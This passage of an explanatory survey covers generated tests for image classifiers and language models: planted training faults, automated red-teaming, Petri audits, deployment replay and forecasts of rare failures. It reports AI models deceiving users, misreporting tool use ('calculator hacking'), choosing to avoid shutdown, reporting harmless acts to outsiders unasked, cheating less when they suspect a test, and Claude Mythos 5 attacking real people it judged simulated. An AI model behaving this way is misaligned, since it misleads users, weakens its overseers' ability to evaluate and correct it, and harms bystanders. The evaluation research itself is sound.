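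Their generator is a conditional VAE, which takes a class label as well as a latent vector, so the 16 latent coordinates can represent what varies within a class, such as brightness, blur and size. To test the stop sign, for example, the program works as follows:

1. It draws 16 random numbers between −1 and 1 and decodes them with the label "stop".
2. It runs the classifier and calculates how each coordinate affects the classifier's error.
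3. It moves every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction that increases the error.
4. It repeats this 20 times, but keeps every coordinate within 0.5 of its starting value.

A coordinate that starts at 0.3 can therefore end anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8. The search needs access to the classifier's internals, but it made 86,000 traffic sign tests in about seven minutes. Speth and colleagues compared the search with random latent vectors on two classifiers for each dataset.

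| Dataset and classifier | Failure rate, random vectors | Failure rate, search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 times |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 times |
| Traffic signs, standard network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 times |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 times |

The 75-fold increase is so large partly because the MNIST classifiers hardly ever failed on random vectors. The failures are also unconfirmed, because nobody checked whether the images still showed the requested sign. Images from the centre of the latent space probably did, since the classifier recognised the decoded sign for all 43 classes. This is less certain further out, because doubling the range of the random vectors raised the failure rate from 8% to 33% without any search, and Speth and colleagues note that distant vectors can decode into unrealistic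 images.

For the "no passing" sign, about 840 of 2,000 tests failed. Clustering the latent vectors of the hardest tests with HDBSCAN gave three groups, so the failure count greatly overstated the number of distinct weaknesses.

To introduce a fault, they gave wrong labels to training pictures with bright edges and trained a new classifier on the altered training set. In one version, the fault affected 10% of the training pictures. They calculated a point in the latent space to represent pictures with bright edges, and measured each cluster centre's distance from it as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For the faulty classifier, a cluster of 385 tests lay at a distance of 0.41, and its centre decoded into a sign with bright surroundings. For the original classifier, every cluster was more than 1.09 away. A similar experiment with thick MNIST digits separated the clusters even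 better.

This is good evidence that clusters of generated failures can reveal a systematic fault, although the test was easy. Speth and colleagues chose brightness and thickness because the VAE already represented them and because clusters with these features appeared even with the original classifiers. They also knew which fault they were looking for. A tester with an ordinary classifier would have only the clusters, and Speth and colleagues don't identify causes for the three groups from the original classifier.

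The search did little to help detect the fault. When the fault affected 30% of the training pictures, about 1,200 of the 2,000 tests found by the search for "no passing" had bright edges, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 random tests. For a fault this common, a tester could probably have skipped the search and clustered the failures from random vectors. The method also failed on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, because the VAE produced only blurred pictures.

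### Irrelevant cues

A classifier may rely on features irrelevant to the task, such as the sky behind a building. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, trained eight networks to make this kind of mistake. One learned to label a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. They then used a GAN to change pictures of palaces until the network confidently classified them as castles, and looked at what had changed.

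The sky became noticeably cloudier in 67% of these tests, and clearer in 73% of those that went from castle to palace. Across the eight faults, the share of tests that revealed the irrelevant cue ranged from 9%, for the slope of a ballpoint pen, to 94%, for the colour saturation of a mountain. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same counts for unbiased networks, since turning an alp into a volcano may well reduce the saturation even without the fault.

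Dunn and colleagues also tested a leading ImageNet classifier to which they had added no faults. They generated at least 200 failures for each pair of classes, but couldn't describe their cause in simple terms. A network may rely on textures or patterns that people don't notice, and grouping failures by named features would not help in that case.

They did find evidence that these faults differ from the ones that pixel noise exposes. Two networks trained to resist pixel noise correctly classified 56% and 53% of the noise-based tests made for the original classifier, but only 27% and 24% of the GAN's tests. If both kinds of test had exposed the same faults, the training should have helped equally with both. Some of the GAN's pictures may have had wrong labels, though, because in an earlier human study of the method, only about 80% of the pictures kept the label of their seed.

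### Changing one learned feature at a time

Detect, the tool from Chen and colleagues, does not require anyone to introduce a fault. Its StyleGAN has 9,088 channels, each tending to control one visible trait. To test a network that recognises glasses, Detect generates a face and calculates which channels most affect the network's raw score for "glasses". It keeps the channels that, when changed, reduce the score by more than 40%. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, then checks whether the glasses themselves changed.

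If the glasses changed, the feature is relevant, and Detect searches along it for the decision boundary. If they didn't, the network relied on an irrelevant cue, which Chen and colleagues call a spurious feature. In that case the correct answer cannot have changed, so the tester doesn't need a label. But a 40% drop in the score may not change the network's answer, so Detect can expose a dependence that has not yet caused a failure.

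Chen and colleagues compared two networks with almost equal accuracy at detecting glasses, a ResNet50 at 99.7% and a vision transformer called SWAG at 99.2%. They chose SWAG for its reported resistance to irrelevant cues, but only 41% of the channels that influenced its score were relevant, compared with 65% for ResNet50. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this difference, or that ResNet50's irrelevant cues included eyebrow height and clothing while SWAG responded more to lighting and the width of the face.

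The comparison between the two networks is less reliable. It includes only channels that mattered for more than one face, which leaves out about two thirds of SWAG's influential changes and a quarter of ResNet50's. The channels also don't separate traits perfectly, so a change to the eyebrows may slightly alter the frames.

Retraining ResNet50's last layer on a mixture of original and generated faces raised its accuracy on held-out generated faces from 93.5% to 100%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary faces. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the channel analysis afterwards, so it is unclear whether the network stopped relying on eyebrows.

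### Changing features that people have named

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) presents SeFaR, a tool that starts from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tester supplies pictures for which the network meets the requirement and a tree of features that should make no difference, such as the other vehicle's colour and type.

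A diffusion model edits one feature in each picture, and SeFaR runs the network on the results. A vision-language model compares each failing picture with its original and describes the differences. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and edits the most common differences separately in the next round. SeFaR can also add features that the tester left out, such as the colour teal.

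The second round matters because a feature that is common among failing pictures may be just as common among passing ones. SeFaR tests whether the feature is responsible for the failures by editing only that feature and measuring the failure rate. For each feature, Mozumder and colleagues took 100 pictures that had passed and made ten edited versions of each.

| Requirement | Edited feature | Failure rate |
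|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| Do not steer left out of the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |

The colour of the vehicle in front is an irrelevant cue. Perhaps the network associates green with a green traffic light, but nobody tested this explanation. A dust storm, by contrast, can hide a rock and make the task harder.

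Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the condition in the requirement, for example that a vehicle was close in front. For the driving scenes, the checking networks were only 94.5% accurate, so most of the pictures that seemed to violate the condition could have been misclassified. The editing itself could also cause failures unrelated to the named feature. Changing the whole background caused no failures for four of the driving requirements, which suggests that editing alone is not enough to cause them, but it caused failures in 90% of tests for the requirement about steering left. An edit that left the scene visibly unchanged would have been a useful control for that requirement.

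### Which aim finds which kind of fault

For confusable classes, the evidence favours boundary testing. Kang and colleagues planted label mix-ups, and at least the small ones showed up more clearly in SINVAD's success rate than in ordinary test errors. A targeted search also groups its failures by class pair from the start.

Tests that reveal a classifier's reliance on irrelevant cues don't clearly belong to either distribution coverage or boundary probing. Dunn's method and Detect both use the classifier's scores to guide the search, as boundary searches do. SeFaR doesn't use the scores and works through a list of features, which is closer to distribution coverage. All three can expose this reliance because they make visible changes that a person or a model can describe. For this kind of fault, controlling what changes in an input seems to matter more than which part of the input space is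 searched.

The link between distribution coverage and under-represented combinations is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the Munich study, traffic signs with few training pictures tended to fail more often, but the VAE was trained on just as few of them and may have generated them badly. Mozumder and colleagues argue that combined changes make a network more vulnerable, because changing the lighting and the traffic-light pole together caused failures in 51.3% of tests. If the two changes acted independently, the expected rate would be $1 - 0.709 \times 0.733$, or 48%, which is almost the same. Green trucks caused failures less often than green vehicles in general (25.5% against 39.7%).

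Researchers could test this directly by removing digits that are both thick and steeply slanted from a classifier's training data, while keeping digits that are only thick or only slanted. They could then count how many tests CIT4DNN, random sampling and a boundary search each need to find the gap. They would have to train the VAE on the complete data, since otherwise it might not be able to generate the missing digits either.

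## Language models that write tests for other language models

A chatbot is a language model, a network that reads text and writes more text, and it can answer the same question in many ways. People can write only a limited number of test questions by hand, so testers also use a second language model to write more. They face the same choice as testers of image classifiers. They can use requests like those the chatbot will get from its users, or search for requests that lead to unacceptable answers.

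### What replaces the distribution and the boundary

Deployment traffic, meaning the conversations people have with the model after release, takes the place of the data distribution. The developer of a popular chatbot has an unusual advantage because it may have records of millions of conversations with the previous version, while outside testers rarely have such records.

For language models, the edge between acceptable and unacceptable answers takes the place of the decision boundary. A chatbot usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so it may refuse a harmful request 99 times and comply the next time. This makes $f(x)$, which is 0 or 1 for an image classifier, a probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability of a request, the chance that a single answer shows a particular bad behaviour.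 If the model has to pick one of two written options, the edge lies where this probability is 0.5.

The comparison with a decision boundary is looser for open-ended answers. The gap between a classifier's two highest scores shows how close a picture is to the boundary, but a chatbot has no score for "unacceptable". Someone has to describe what counts as unacceptable, and a judge, often another language model, has to apply that description. Stricter instructions for the judge therefore move the boundary even if the chatbot stays the same.

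A chatbot also has no fixed list of classes on the other side of the decision boundary. A search that starts from an MNIST 5 can only end at one of nine other digits, while a search that starts from an ordinary request might end at a lie, a leak of private data or a failure nobody has named. A chatbot's input also includes its own earlier answers in the conversation, so changing the model changes the input distribution, whereas MNIST's digits are the same for every network.

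### Searching for bad answers

Companies used to pay people to write questions that might provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. The expense limited the number and variety of the questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the questions instead. They put these to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies.

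The methods for generating tests ranged from asking a language model for questions to training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Asking for questions resembles decoding random latent vectors, while reinforcement learning is closer to SINVAD's search, because earlier results influence later tests. As with images, a developer cannot tell from the number of failures how often users would see one or how many faults caused them. The count also includes any inoffensive replies that the classifier wrongly labeled offensive.

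Later tools, such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, test whole conversations. The tester writes a "seed instruction", a few sentences that describe a situation and a behaviour to look for, such as whether a model will deceive its user to reach a goal. An auditor model then plans the test and plays every role except that of the tested model. It can write the user's messages and the system prompt, and invent tools and their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores.

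Petri's auditor adapts to the tested model's replies, but it has no score gap to guide it toward the border between good and bad answers. Petri therefore searches for clear failures, as HyNeA does for images.

In a pilot with 111 seed instructions and 14 models, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

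The pilot's most informative result came from changing one thing in a scenario at a time, as SeFaR does with pictures. Some models, working as agents in a fictional company, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic found that this happened much less when the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act on its own. GPT-5's score for the behaviour fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. But some models also tried to report things that were explicitly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. They made the same kind of error as a classifier that still answers 5 after the picture has become a 6, because they didn't change their response when the right response changed.

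The averages are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of 100 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive its user, and it does so in half of them, for a deception rate of 10%. If 40 of the seeds gave it that opportunity and it still deceived the user in half of them, the same model would have a rate of 20%.

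Even the ranking of models can depend on the mix of seeds. If one model deceives customers in sales scenarios and another deceives patients in medical ones, the model that deceives in the type of scenario with more seeds looks worse.

The second version used 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, so each tested model received 1,086 scores. Judges from three companies make it less likely that one judge's quirks decide the result. But all the scores come from the same 181 situations, so they provide no information about situations that nobody thought to include.

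### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of earlier conversations can avoid inventing situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-5 series. Their method works as follows:

1. The program draws random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. It uses only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.
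2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
3. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
4. A grader model checks the answer for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

The share of answers that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. The method is proportional sampling with slightly out-of-date probabilities, and the developer can check the forecast against real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production data.

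The method's random sample was compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. This is close to a direct comparison of covering the distribution with probing the boundary, because both sets come from real use but one contains only hard cases. For rates that changed by at least half between models, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in only 7, about as well as chance. A model can evidently improve on the messages that made its predecessor misbehave while getting worse in ordinary use, or the reverse.

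The random sample did only about as well overall as another baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The random sample's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates had hardly changed, but among the 11 that had changed by at least half, the random sample's forecast was closer for 8. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The method is most useful when a new model differs substantially from the old one, though the developer doesn't know in advance whether it will.

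The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test system and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

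That is reassuring about the old conversations but less so about models that use tools, because the test system has to imitate every website and file the model might touch. In a separate experiment, a language model imitated the tools in OpenAI employees' coding sessions, and GPT-5.4 compared the resulting sessions side by side with the real ones. Without extra help, the simulated sessions passed for real in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could see, among other things, the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool results. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart, though a stronger judge might still see a difference.

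Testers without access to private records can still make useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI's models, so forecasts for other companies' models may be less accurate.

A random sample can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. By the $3/p$ rule, a sample needs about 100,000 answers to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case at that rate. The reviewer then has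 to recognise it.

Replaying conversations is unlikely to catch much rarer failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as DeepEST does for classifiers, but they have not yet tried it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

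Jones and colleagues instead test a small number of requests, measure how close each one comes to producing a bad answer, and extrapolate from those measurements.

A single answer to a request shows only whether that answer failed. The elicitation probability is more informative, since a request with a probability of 0.001 is more worrying than one with a probability of 0.000001, even if the model refuses both when tested. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest elicitation probability among $n$ requests. With 1,000 test requests, a tester can measure $Q_p(100)$ and roughly estimate $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but a model in use might receive 100,000 such requests.

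To reach further, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of requests above a score $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, once $\psi$ is high enough. The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. By definition, a share $1/n$ of requests lies above the score $Q_\psi(n)$, so $-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$, and therefore

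$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

The program fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and then inserts a larger $n$.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.00001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.0001. The line through just these two points has $a = -10.3$ and $b = -29.8$.

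| Requests $n$ | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst request | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.00001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.00 | 0.0006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.77 | 0.0028 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds 0.22 to the score. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore get a bad answer about once in 360 attempts, although no request in the test got one nearly that often.

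The forecast in this example is also fragile. If the second measurement had been 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been 0.0095, more than three times as high. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but all ten come from the same small group of unusual requests.

The risk of a bad answer depends on all the requests a model receives, not only the worst one. If request $i$ elicits a bad answer with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad answer in $n$ requests is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. For 100,000 requests with an elicitation probability of 0.00001 each, that chance is 63%.

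### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests as the test and up to 90,000 others to represent the model's use. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer from the tested model's word probabilities. They made their forecasts by fitting a line to the top ten scores and, for comparison, by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

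| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 means a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts are usually reasonable but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell which are which. Larger tests improved the forecasts. With 900 test requests and 90,000 in use, 86% were within a factor of ten.

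The direction of the errors also matters for safety, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so the line more often overestimated the danger.

These forecasts cover one exact wording of a harmful answer, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error for the worst request was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. However, checking for a keyword is a crude way to judge answers, and sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests takes as many answers as trying 100,000 different requests once. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that look safe, since only the top ten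 matter.

Another experiment tested forecasts of misaligned choices. A language model wrote 100,000 system prompts, such as ones for a medical or sales assistant. Given these prompts, the tested model chose between two actions, one of which might give it more power or keep it from being shut down. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average. But multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it is free to act.

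The forecasts can also guide a search by helping a tester with a fixed budget choose between two models that write attacks, one of which costs 10 to 100 times as much per request. Extrapolating from small samples picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, extrapolation picked the better model 79% of the time.

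Jones and colleagues note that a search for bad answers, like a search for a classifier's failures, can find cases too rare to occur in use and miss others. Forecasting assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in use, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and the experiments did not cover this. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while a popular chatbot answers billions of requests.

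### When a model suspects a test

A language model reads everything around a request and may notice signs that the situation is artificial, whereas an image classifier responds to a picture in the same way in the laboratory and on the road. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested.

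A model's suspicion that it is being tested can badly bias the measured failure rate. Suppose that a model behaves unacceptably in 5% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of the tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 1.2%. If it suspects nothing in actual use, the true rate is 5%. Excluding the tests in which the model voiced suspicion would help only if it always voiced its suspicions.

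The invented 5% and 1% may not be far-fetched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice told it in the first line of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it measures the effect on behaviour, not just how often the model mentions tests.

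Developers' reports often omit that effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, but gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

Models can learn to look for tests without being taught to. OpenAI found that as it trained its o3 model to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. These remarks also affected how often the model misbehaved. Later training can remove them without removing their cause. In one scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.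 OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The ordinary evaluations often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Because GPT-5.2 was asked to look for tests, the results don't show how often a model would recognise one unprompted, but a model that misses a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it unprompted.

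Written scenarios take more work to make plausible. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a model that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible, roughly as Dola's validator does for pictures. Together with more realistic seeds, this check reduced voiced suspicion of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47%. Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed. For example, testing whether a model abuses secret information requires giving it some.

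More realistic scenarios also made some models less likely to take drastic steps on their own. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the models had probably overlooked the temptations, which had become less obvious. A lower failure rate after such a change may therefore mean the test has become weaker.

AISI built on Petri to make a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri itself. To find out whether the remaining clues that it was a test came from the tasks or the environment, AISI also ran tasks taken from its staff's use of a coding agent.

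Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.
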